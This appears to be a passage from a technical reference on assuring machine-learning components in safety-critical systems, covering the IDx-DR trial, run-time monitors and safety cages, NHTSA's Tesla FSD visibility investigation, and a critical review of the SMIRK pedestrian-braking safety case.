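A medical trial shows how to avoid several of these problems. The IDx-DR system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on patients at ten primary care sites in the United States. The developers froze the software before the trial, and the thresholds were set before anyone saw the results. Sensitivity (also called recall), the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

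The trial enrolled 900 patients and analysed 819, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The system identified 173 of these and cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial had deliberately recruited more high-risk patients than a clinic would normally see, so the researchers adjusted the results for this.

| Measure | Threshold | Adjusted result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
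| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

An independent reading centre determined who had the disease, using more detailed images than the system received. Ordinary clinic employees with a few hours of training took the photographs, as they would in normal use. Each patient counted once, although the system used several photographs of each.

The whole interval for specificity is above its threshold, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity may be below 85%. The stricter rule used for the pedestrian detector requires the whole interval to be above the threshold, and under that rule the result for sensitivity is undetermined. With the same measured sensitivity of 87.2%, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to raise the lower end of the interval to 85%. Setting a threshold in advance prevents people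 from moving it later, but they also have to decide in advance whether the measured value or the lower end of its interval must exceed the threshold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a device category for retinal diagnostic software. Its rule for this category requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct) under the expected conditions of use, and to give a confidence interval for each. The rule does not set a minimum sensitivity. Manufacturers must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras, and must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent.

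In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA extended similar advice to AI-enabled medical devices generally. The draft recommends test data that are separate from the training data and represent the intended patients, with results for relevant subgroups as well as the average. Under separate FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can also obtain approval in advance for planned changes to a model. To do so, it must describe each change, the test it will run and the acceptance criteria.

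## Detecting unacceptable states in operation and revising the boundary

A car in traffic cannot count the pedestrians its detector misses, so a monitor has to measure another signal. The safety case therefore needs evidence that this signal correlates with the detector's errors.

### Five signals and their link to error

Engineers can test any signal by calculating it for labelled recordings, grouping the recordings by its value and comparing the component's error rate across the groups. If the error rate is the same in every group, the signal is useless as a monitor. Each of the five common signals also has its own weakness, which the evidence has to address.

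Image quality covers brightness, contrast, blur and haze. Engineers link it to error by degrading labelled images in steps and measuring recall at each step. In the BSI example, this method gave a haze limit of 0.5 for the stop-sign detector. Engineers also need recordings of real fog, because the limit is of little use if real fog affects the detector differently.

Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input is. A purple car may be unlike anything in the training images but easy to detect, while a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk may be familiar but hard to detect. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Guérin and others in which methods that detected unfamiliar inputs well were not necessarily good safety monitors. A published safety case for a pedestrian braking system relies partly on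 an anomaly detector of this kind. To justify using such a monitor, engineers have to measure missed detections at each distance from the training data, not just how well the monitor separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

The model's uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain, because most models already produce a confidence score. Engineers check whether about 90% of detections scored at 90% are real. They have to repeat the check in bad weather, because a model can become less accurate when conditions change while its scores stay just as high. A detector scores only the objects it detects, so a pedestrian it misses completely has no score.

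Disagreement between sensors reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose a camera misses 10 vehicles in 1,000. If a radar misses 2 of those 10, it detects the other 8, and the monitor can respond to the disagreement. If heavy rain makes the radar miss 8 of the 10, disagreement reveals only 2. Engineers therefore have to count shared errors separately for each operating condition.

A physical plausibility check compares an output with what the laws of motion allow. For example, a lorry cannot vanish or jump 20 metres between two video frames. Engineers can count how many known errors and how many correct outputs break such a rule. The check cannot reveal a lorry that the detector never reported, because an empty road is also plausible.

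### The safety cage

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024), published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) for European space projects, describes how to build a monitor into a system. It recommends a safety cage, a set of rules that blocks every path to a catastrophic state.

A learned component might control the pressure in a spacecraft's propellant pipes, where a burst pipe is a catastrophic state. The designers write a safety invariant, a condition that rules out catastrophic states as long as it holds, such as "the pressure stays below 30 bar" (the figures are invented). If the pressure can rise by another 3 bar while a valve closes, the cage has to react by the time the pressure reaches 27 bar. States from 27 to 30 bar are then warning states, in which the system is still safe but has to act.

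Each safety rule pairs a condition with a scripted response. The response may be an inhibition, which prevents a change (for example, by refusing a command to raise the pressure), or an action, which forces one (for example, by opening a relief valve).

In another of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaches an object in orbit and uses a learned component to estimate the distance from camera images. The cage works as follows:

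1. The component estimates the distance from the latest image.
2. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm for tracking motion, calculates the range in which the distance should lie.
3. The cage compares the estimate with this range.
4. If the estimate is outside the range, the cage raises an alarm.
5. The spacecraft's fault-handling software switches to the other sensors or steers away from the object.
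6. Engineers correct the component once the spacecraft is operating normally again, using a log of what the component and the cage received and produced.

The filter needs measurements from a source other than the component. If it used only the component's distance estimates, it would follow a slow drift in their errors and accept each new estimate as plausible.

ECSS advises designers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A learned monitor adds its own failure modes, and it may fail in the same fog as the detector it monitors. Conventional code is easier to verify, but a few hand-written rules may not recognise a mixture of haze, blur and low light. A designer can combine the two by letting a learned monitor trigger the fallback early while conventional code enforces a simple limit on brightness or speed that the monitor cannot override.

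### Leaving time for the fallback

A monitor that triggers exactly at the boundary is too late, because the car keeps moving while the monitor confirms the problem and the fallback begins. ECSS makes the required reaction time a main factor in designing the cage.

Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s. Its automatic brakes respond in 0.5 seconds and slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 metres to stop. The detector must therefore detect a stationary vehicle from at least 75 metres away. The car then enters a fog bank, where the detection range shrinks by 1 metre for every 2 metres the car drives. The monitor takes 1 second to confirm the fog, and the driver takes another 3 seconds to take over. In those 4 seconds, the car travels 100 metres and the detection range shrinks by 50 metres.

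The monitor must therefore trigger while the range is still 75 + 50 = 125 metres. In general,

warning range = stopping distance + r × v × (t₁ + t₂)

where v is the speed, r is the range lost per metre driven, t₁ is the time the monitor needs and t₂ is the time before the fallback begins. All the values here are assumptions, and the driver's reaction time has the largest effect.

| Fallback | Time before it begins | Warning range |
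|---|---|---|
| Car slows by itself | 1 second | 88 metres |
| Driver takes over within 3 seconds | 4 seconds | 125 metres |
| Driver takes over within 7 seconds | 8 seconds | 175 metres |

The approach in the first row works if the car slows at 2.5 m/s² or more, because its stopping distance then shrinks faster than its detection range. A system that depends on an inattentive driver needs about twice the warning range of one that slows the car itself, so it has to stop operating in much lighter fog.

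No margin helps if the detection range drops suddenly, as when a car comes over a hill into low sun. For such cases, the designers have to add a sensor that glare does not affect or have the car drive slowly enough beforehand. The fallback can also be dangerous. ECSS notes that a system moving from an unsafe state to a safe one can pass through other unsafe states. A driver who takes over in fog may see no farther than the camera did, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind.

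### Choosing the monitor threshold

In the ECSS handbook's example of a lunar lander, a learned component estimates the height at which to fire the engine. Firing too late crashes the lander, while firing too early uses more fuel, which matters little as long as enough remains. The designers can therefore accept many early firings to prevent a late one. Road vehicles rarely have a fallback with such minor consequences.

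For example, a fleet's driving might be divided into 100,000 one-minute stretches. In 1,000 of them, the detector is degraded, meaning it does not meet its requirement. If the car continues without a fallback in a degraded stretch, the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000. A fallback has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a crash, whether or not it was needed. The table compares three monitor thresholds, again with invented numbers.

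| Monitor setting | Missed warnings | Needless fallbacks | All fallbacks | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Loose | 200 | 99 | 899 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 50 | 990 | 1,940 | 0.15 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 9,900 | 10,890 | 0.55 |

The sensitive setting misses the fewest degraded stretches but causes more crashes than the loose one, because it triggers so many fallbacks. If the fallback were 20 times safer, the sensitive setting would be the best of the three. If it were 10 times more dangerous, the medium setting would cause 1.02 crashes, slightly more than having no monitor.

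For a single moment, the car should fall back when

q × h > f

where q is the probability that the detector is degraded, h is the risk of carrying on if it is, and f is the risk of the fallback. With the numbers above, the car should fall back when q exceeds 5%. The formula ignores the small risk of driving with a healthy detector and assumes that the fallback is equally risky in fog and in sunshine. In fact, the fallback is probably riskier in fog.

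Manufacturers have to measure f for their own fallback. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the US regulator ended the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. This suggests that brief needless braking is often harmless, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk of stopping on a motorway.

Frequent false warnings may also lead people, over time, to ignore a monitor or switch it off, as Vardal and colleagues point out. In the table, the sensitive setting triggers ten needless fallbacks for each degraded stretch it catches. If drivers learned to dismiss its warnings, the effective number of missed warnings would be far higher than 10.

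### A learned monitor for speed signs

Vardal and colleagues built a monitor for a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. The network was 98% accurate on 4,110 clear images. The researchers applied 25 combinations of haze and blur, with five levels of each, to every image, which produced 102,750 images. For each combination, they measured the network's accuracy and assigned one of three states.

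| Accuracy of the sign reader | Response of the vehicle | Combinations of haze and blur |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

They then trained a second neural network to recognise the state from a single image. It classified 92% of images correctly. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would be correct for 60%, so this one clearly learned something about the condition of the images.

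The result probably overstates how well the monitor would work on the road. The researchers divided the degraded images at random into training and test sets, so almost every test image had other versions of the same photograph in the training set. The test also used the same 25 combinations as the training, so it did not measure how the monitor responds to new signs or to haze that covers only half the image. The researchers plan more realistic tests.

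The monitor also detects conditions, not individual errors. At the edge of the normal state, the sign reader is wrong for three images in ten, and a perfect monitor would still let the vehicle drive normally. Whether this is acceptable depends on the 70% limit. Vardal and colleagues want engineers to derive such limits from the safety analysis of the whole system, but they chose 70% as an illustration.

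A monitor with an accuracy of 92% would assign the wrong state to between one and two images a second if the camera takes 20 images a second. Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several high-risk images before the monitor gives a warning. This removes isolated errors, but it uses time that the fallback needs, and it does not help if the monitor misclassifies the same fog in image after image.

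Another problem is that the monitor always outputs one of its three states and cannot report that the state is undetermined, even in conditions that are new to it, such as snow. Designers could add a check for unfamiliar images and treat these as a warning state, but this would cause more needless fallbacks.

### Leaving the domain without knowing it

These monitors mostly look for conditions that an engineer thought of. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a neural network's real operating domain differs from the written one. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and traffic, but the network processes arrays of numbers and may fail where a person sees nothing unusual. In their example, an object detector mistook street art on a building for a bus. The car could be well inside its written domain, so a monitor for fog or darkness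 would not respond.

Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. It did not warn the distracted safety driver. In their view, a more detailed written domain and more training data would close only a few such gaps and might create false confidence.

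One proposal is to probe the trained model to find where it works, then monitor for the gaps where it does not. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and no other measure dealt with it better. The proposal's proponents are unsure how feasible this is, because engineers would have to translate the model's internal patterns into something they can recognise on a road, and each retraining could move the gaps.

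The speed-sign monitor partly solves this problem, because its states depend on where the sign reader's accuracy falls. But the researchers still chose haze and blur from a list of problems that people thought likely. Monitoring the component's outputs relies less on such a list. A monitor could respond whenever an object changes class several times within a second, whatever the cause, and this rule might have triggered in Tempe. It would not respond to a stable error like the painted bus. Designers have to rely on other protection, such as a lower speed, for errors that no monitor can recognise, and reserve part of the risk target for them.

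### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

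Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras and radar in mid-2021, and introduced a degradation detection system to recognise when camera visibility was no longer good enough. The system serves as a monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings of the first phase, which ended on 18 March 2026. By then, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Glare and airborne dust are among the conditions of concern. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A plausibility check might detect that a tracked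 vehicle has disappeared, but not that the software has missed a vehicle entirely.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

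NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and includes six more incidents that may be related.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what a safety case for a monitor that detects obscured views would contain. Tesla has to state how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage. It also has to give the confidence value that triggers each alert, and the monitor's numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and misses.

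Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between missed and false warnings. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what testing Tesla did. It also asks how updates that reduced false detections and needless braking affected the number of missed warnings. A less noticeable alert annoys drivers less, but it may lengthen their reaction time, which the warning range has to cover.

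The letter also questions whether drivers know the system's limits. It cites a public statement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches the system's capabilities. Drivers who believe the statement have little reason to watch for fog or glare.

The investigation has not established that FSD has a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this will not show how much of the driving was in poor visibility. In August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false detections. By early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

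### Indicators after release

Crashes are too rare to serve as the main evidence that a boundary still holds, so operators need measurements that reveal problems sooner. If 100 shuttles each drive 10 hours a day and just meet the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause about one death every 27 years on average.

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses these indicators to test whether the case remains valid after release. One claim for the shuttle is that the camera misses at most 4 stop signs in 1,000. The operator can check this at the end of each day by comparing the camera's reports with the map.

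At two signs an hour, the fleet passes 2,000 signs a day, so a camera at its limit misses 8 a day on average. Suppose the operator investigates any day with 17 or more misses. If the misses are independent, a camera at its limit will reach 17 by chance about once in 270 days. A camera that misses twice as many signs will reach it on 43% of days, so the operator will usually notice within two or three days.

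This indicator cannot count misses at signs that are not on the map, where the shuttle depends entirely on the camera. One worn sign on a busy route can also produce 50 misses in a day. The operator should therefore report the number of different signs missed as well as the total number of misses, and have people check a sample of the recordings for signs that are not on the map.

ECSS recommends tracking inputs and outputs as well as errors. A camera sensor that wears out may produce darker and darker images, and a record of average brightness would show this before the detector starts to fail. It is also useful to track how often the system comes close to the limits of its safety cage. If the number of warning states doubles in a month, something has changed, even if the fallback has worked every time.

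### Testing a new version in shadow mode

Operators often respond to a worsening indicator by retraining the component. ECSS advises against replacing the old version immediately, because the new one may be worse. In a shadow deployment, both versions process the same images, but the system uses only the old version's output. Developers compare the results before replacing the old version.

Shadow mode saves a lot of labelling. Suppose the two versions of a stop-sign detector disagree on 60 of 10,000 approaches to real signs. People need to check only those 60. If the new version was right in 40 cases and the old one in 20, the new version missed 20 fewer signs. But this does not give the miss rate of either version, because both may have missed the same signs on the other approaches. It also does not show how the vehicle would have behaved if the other version had been in control. A detector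 that reports a sign one second earlier makes the car brake earlier, which changes every later image.

After a successful shadow test, the operator can use the new version in a small share of cases and gradually increase that share, which ECSS calls a canary deployment. This exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault, but rare faults take longer to find when the share is small.

### Carrying the safety case over to new conditions

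A change to the vehicle or its surroundings can invalidate the safety case before any indicator worsens. The manufacturer may fit a different camera, the operator may add a route, or a city may introduce a new sign design. The case should therefore list both the indicator thresholds and the changes that require a new assessment.

Researchers at York, including several who worked on AMLAS, proposed a process for this in 2023, called transfer assurance. As Vardal and colleagues outline it, the process has three stages:

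1. Initial development: the developers follow AMLAS to produce the component and its safety case. They also create monitors for changes that would invalidate the case, and justify their choice of monitors.
2. Change analysis: when a monitor triggers a response, engineers assess the effect of the change on the safety case and decide how to update the component.
3. Redevelopment: the developers retrain the model, repeat the parts of AMLAS that the change affects, and rebuild the monitors. They then deploy the updated component with its new monitors and revised safety case.

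Suppose the shuttle operator expands to a city where many stop signs are faded. The limit of 4 misses in 1,000 still applies if the shuttles pass as many signs an hour and face the same traffic. The developers need new training and test images because the old ones no longer represent the route. Repeating only the affected parts saves effort, but somebody has to show that the other parts are unaffected. If traffic in the new city is heavier, for instance, running a stop sign is more likely to cause a collision, so the limit has to change.

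The monitors need rebuilding after retraining because they were designed around the old model's weaknesses. For example, if the retrained sign reader is more accurate in haze, the old monitor will stop the vehicle unnecessarily. If the sign reader is less accurate on blurred images, the old monitor will let the vehicle continue when it should stop.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Transfer assurance begins after a change has occurred. Under the FDA guidance of December 2024, makers of medical devices can instead agree on changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan includes the changes, tests and acceptance criteria, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can make those changes without a new application.

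A company that sells eye-screening software might plan to support a second camera model. It could commit to testing the retrained software on 900 new patients with the disease and releasing it only if the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is above 85%. It could not use this plan to start screening for a different disease, because that would change the device's intended use.

The plan prevents the company from choosing an acceptance threshold to fit its results. It should also limit how many retrained versions the company may test on the same patients.

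Cars in the United States have no comparable approval step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can change the software remotely. NHTSA opened its engineering analysis in March 2026, nearly two years after Tesla began updating its visibility monitor. At that point, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

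## Writing and judging the safety argument: a pedestrian braking system

A safety case reviewer reads a written argument that connects test results, thresholds and monitors to a claim about safety, and looks for steps that do not follow. The reviewer rarely repeats the tests. AMLAS provides a standard structure for the argument. SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system, has a complete public safety case that shows what a reviewer can find.

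### The AMLAS argument pattern

AMLAS presents arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with branching claims. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. This claim assumes that the engineers of the whole system set the right requirements.

At this level, a requirement might be that the component detects pedestrians in time for the car to stop. Developers cannot test a model against that wording, so they translate it into requirements for the model, such as a minimum recall. The argument then needs two claims:

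- Satisfaction claim: the model meets its requirements.
- Validity claim: the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements.

If the required recall is 93%, a test result of 95% supports the satisfaction claim. The validity claim needs a reason why 93% is enough for the car to stop in time.

Most of the pattern supports the satisfaction claim. Each performance or robustness requirement has its own branch, where developers must show that the model passed its tests, that the testers worked independently, that the test data could reveal a violation, and that the test platform resembles the real one. Separate arguments cover the data, the training process, and deployment. For example, developers may have to store a network's weights at lower precision to run it on the car's computer, and must then repeat the tests on that computer.

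Only the validation results support the validity claim. According to Hawkins and colleagues, these usually come from expert review or from simulating a system that obeys the requirements. The validity claim is usually the weaker of the two, because testing shows when a model misses its threshold but not when the threshold is too low. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question for AMLAS.

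They also describe a failure of this kind in a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. During deployment, its developers discovered a hazard missing from their original analysis. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map, and a test of classification accuracy would have counted that result as a success.

### SMIRK's hazards, operating domain and thresholds

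In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, their own pedestrian braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They published the software, the images and the safety case, so outsiders can check almost every step.

SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
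2. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training images.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues call this ghost braking. It can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it.

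The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

Several of the thresholds come from earlier work. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for a car approaching a crossing in town, and Borg and colleagues adapted some of them for SMIRK.

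| Requirement | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | Earlier work by some of the same researchers |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | Earlier work by some of the same researchers |
| Sequences of five images with at most one miss, within 80 metres | At least 99% | Gauerhof and colleagues, adapted |
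| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Effect on braking distance |

Two other thresholds are settings inside the component. The decision threshold is a confidence score of 0.448, which Borg and colleagues chose because it gave 0.1% false positives per image on part of the development data. They say this includes a safety margin, but 0.1% is exactly the limit.

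The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar objects well but unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK permanently rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, regardless of later images.

The anomaly detector ignores objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from other shapes at that range. Few of its training images showed pedestrians that close. At speeds above about 9 km/h, a car is more than 10 metres from a stationary object when the four-second warning begins, so the exclusion mainly affects slow driving and objects that appear suddenly.

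### Results for the component

The developers trained the network on three simulated people and one cylinder. Engineers from another company then used 208,884 images to test it on figures that were not in its training data: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
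| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row shows that it fails one. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete component has more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the test report's limit but above the one in the requirement.

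Neither version of the component meets every requirement as written. SMIRK has too many false positives without the anomaly detector, and too many sequences contain repeated misses when the detector is included.

The results for each slice of the data show where the new misses come from. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Slice | Recall, network alone | Recall with anomaly detector |
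|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians, all distances | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Nearer than 50 metres | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| From 50 to 80 metres | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Adult man (the construction worker) | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Adult woman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Borg and colleagues consider children the most difficult slice and show that SMIRK still meets its main limits for them. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover.

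The failures to detect the construction worker are a more serious problem. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the worker. All three people followed the same scripts, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres should show him. By this reference's own calculation, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of those images, which exceeds the 7% limit.

The likely cause is his clothing. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, and the anomaly detector rejects whatever looks unlike its training images. SMIRK is required to reject unfamiliar input, to prevent ghost braking, but also to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. These requirements conflict whenever a pedestrian looks unfamiliar to the detector.

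The anomaly detector removed 431 false positives and added only 20 misses on the developers' own test images, so it initially looked like an improvement with almost no downside. On the independent images, it removed 307 false positives but added nine times as many misses. The independent test could reveal this weakness because the developers had kept the construction worker out of their own data.

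SMIRK missed 22% of the people who were partly outside the image. These misses matter because an emergency brake should detect a person stepping into view at close range. This slice of the data has only 1,031 images, so it hardly affects the average, and SMIRK has no threshold for individual slices.

### Results for the full system

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with another object. They chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. They repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

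SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for another object. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios. In one of the other two, the car was travelling at 11 m/s when a pedestrian appeared 15 metres ahead, and it slowed to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

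Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. A pass is defensible for the first collision, where braking made the impact much less severe. In the second, there was about a second before impact. Braking hard throughout that second would have slowed the car by roughly 7 m/s, but it barely slowed.

The test log shows no delay between the radar's warning and SMIRK's decision to brake. Most of the second probably passed before the radar gave its warning, or between the decision and the brakes' response. Better pedestrian recognition would not have helped, so this problem belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

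The system tests also could not rule out the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the original scenarios and four of the modified ones. If SMIRK ignored him on 9% of approaches, it would still pass all eight tests 47% of the time.

### Where the 93% came from

The satisfaction claim for SMIRK rests on more than 200,000 images, while the validity claim rests mainly on workshops and a formal inspection. In the inspection, representatives of the project's partner organisations read the requirements individually and then discussed them line by line. This method is good for finding ambiguous or missing requirements, but it cannot easily show whether a threshold should be 93% or 98%.

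The 93% figure comes from the AMLAS guidance, which includes a sample requirement to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues say their examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues reused the number and report that they validated it, first in a feasibility study and later in the system tests.

The complete component found about 98% of pedestrians within 80 metres, so those tests show how a component with 98% recall behaves and do not validate the 93% threshold. To validate it, testers would have to deliberately degrade the component until it only just met the requirement, then check whether the car still stopped in time. They would also have to vary how the misses were distributed, because a miss in a single image delays SMIRK by a tenth of a second, but if all the misses involve the same few people, the car never brakes for them.

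The argument also lacks a risk target. The hazard analysis rates severity and controllability, but it sets no limit on how often SMIRK can miss a pedestrian or brake when no pedestrian is there. Without such limits, nobody can calculate whether 93% is too low or unnecessarily high.

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the five-image rule for a camera that takes 30 images a second, so five images cover a sixth of a second. SMIRK uses the same rule but processes 10 images a second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The original rule also relied on a later processing step that ignores changes lasting only one image. SMIRK, as described, can brake after a single detection, so an isolated miss matters little, but one false detection that passes the other checks can cause full braking.

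Even the original figures need checking. Gauerhof and colleagues state that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably if it slows by roughly 20 km/h each second. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. The extra distance may allow for reaction time, and it makes the estimate more cautious. But a team that uses the 50-metre figure for a faster car or a wetter road needs to know how much of it is margin.

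Borrowing a threshold can be reasonable. It gives a project a starting point and makes studies easier to compare, which was one of Borg and colleagues' aims. The safety case then has to show that the reasons behind the threshold also apply to the new system.

### Checking the requirements against one another

A reviewer can test many thresholds with simple arithmetic and no access to the model. For a stationary pedestrian, the four-second warning is consistent with the 80-metre range, since a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in four seconds. But if the pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the gap closes at 85 km/h and the warning begins at 94 metres. The requirements apply only from 80 metres, which leaves 3.4 seconds. That should still be enough for a car with good brakes, but the safety case needs to address the difference.

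The limit of 7% misses does not fit the five-image rule. If a component misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at most one miss in five images is

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

The following figures are this reference's own calculations.

| Misses per image | Sequences with at most one miss |
|---|---|
| 7% | 95.8% |
| 5.8% | 97% |
| 3.3% | 99% |

A component that misses 7% of images would therefore fail both the five-image rule and the looser limit of 97% in the test report. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% or less. If misses came in long runs, the rate would have to be close to 1%. A component can satisfy both requirements, but developers who aim for 7% will probably fail the stricter one.

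The testers calculated accuracy in an unusual way, dividing the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. In the independent test, 5,880 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres contained no pedestrian, so even a perfect component would have scored only 96.3%. If 10% of the images had been empty, a perfect component would have scored 90% and failed.

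The same denominator makes ghost braking look rarer than it is. The false positive rate is an average over a data set in which 96% of the images within 80 metres contain a pedestrian, but ghost braking can happen only where there is no pedestrian. On the developers' test images, the network alone had 0.42% false positives per image. Almost all came from cones and spheres, and they equalled about 10% of the images without a pedestrian. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes in both tests, so the final result is good. But the 0.1% limit would allow false positives in about 2.7% of the pedestrian-free images in the independent test, and a different mix of images would change that share.

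The false positive count also includes some detections of real pedestrians. The test counts a detection as a false positive if its box and the correct box have an intersection over union below 0.5. Most of the false positives that remained after the anomaly check were detections of distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been correct. The safety case therefore needs a separate count of the errors that could cause ghost braking.

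### Reporting requirements met in only part of the domain

As Hawkins explains in the BSI guide, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the engineers of the whole vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements or meets them in only part of its input space, the range of inputs it is supposed to handle. Developers must also list the known weaknesses and the part of the input space that each one affects.

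For SMIRK, the report would include the construction worker within 50 metres, people partly outside the image, and the sequences with repeated misses. Borg and colleagues keep a similar record, which AMLAS calls an erroneous behaviour log. Their log includes partly visible people, distant children and the anomaly detector's unreliability at close range, but not the construction worker.

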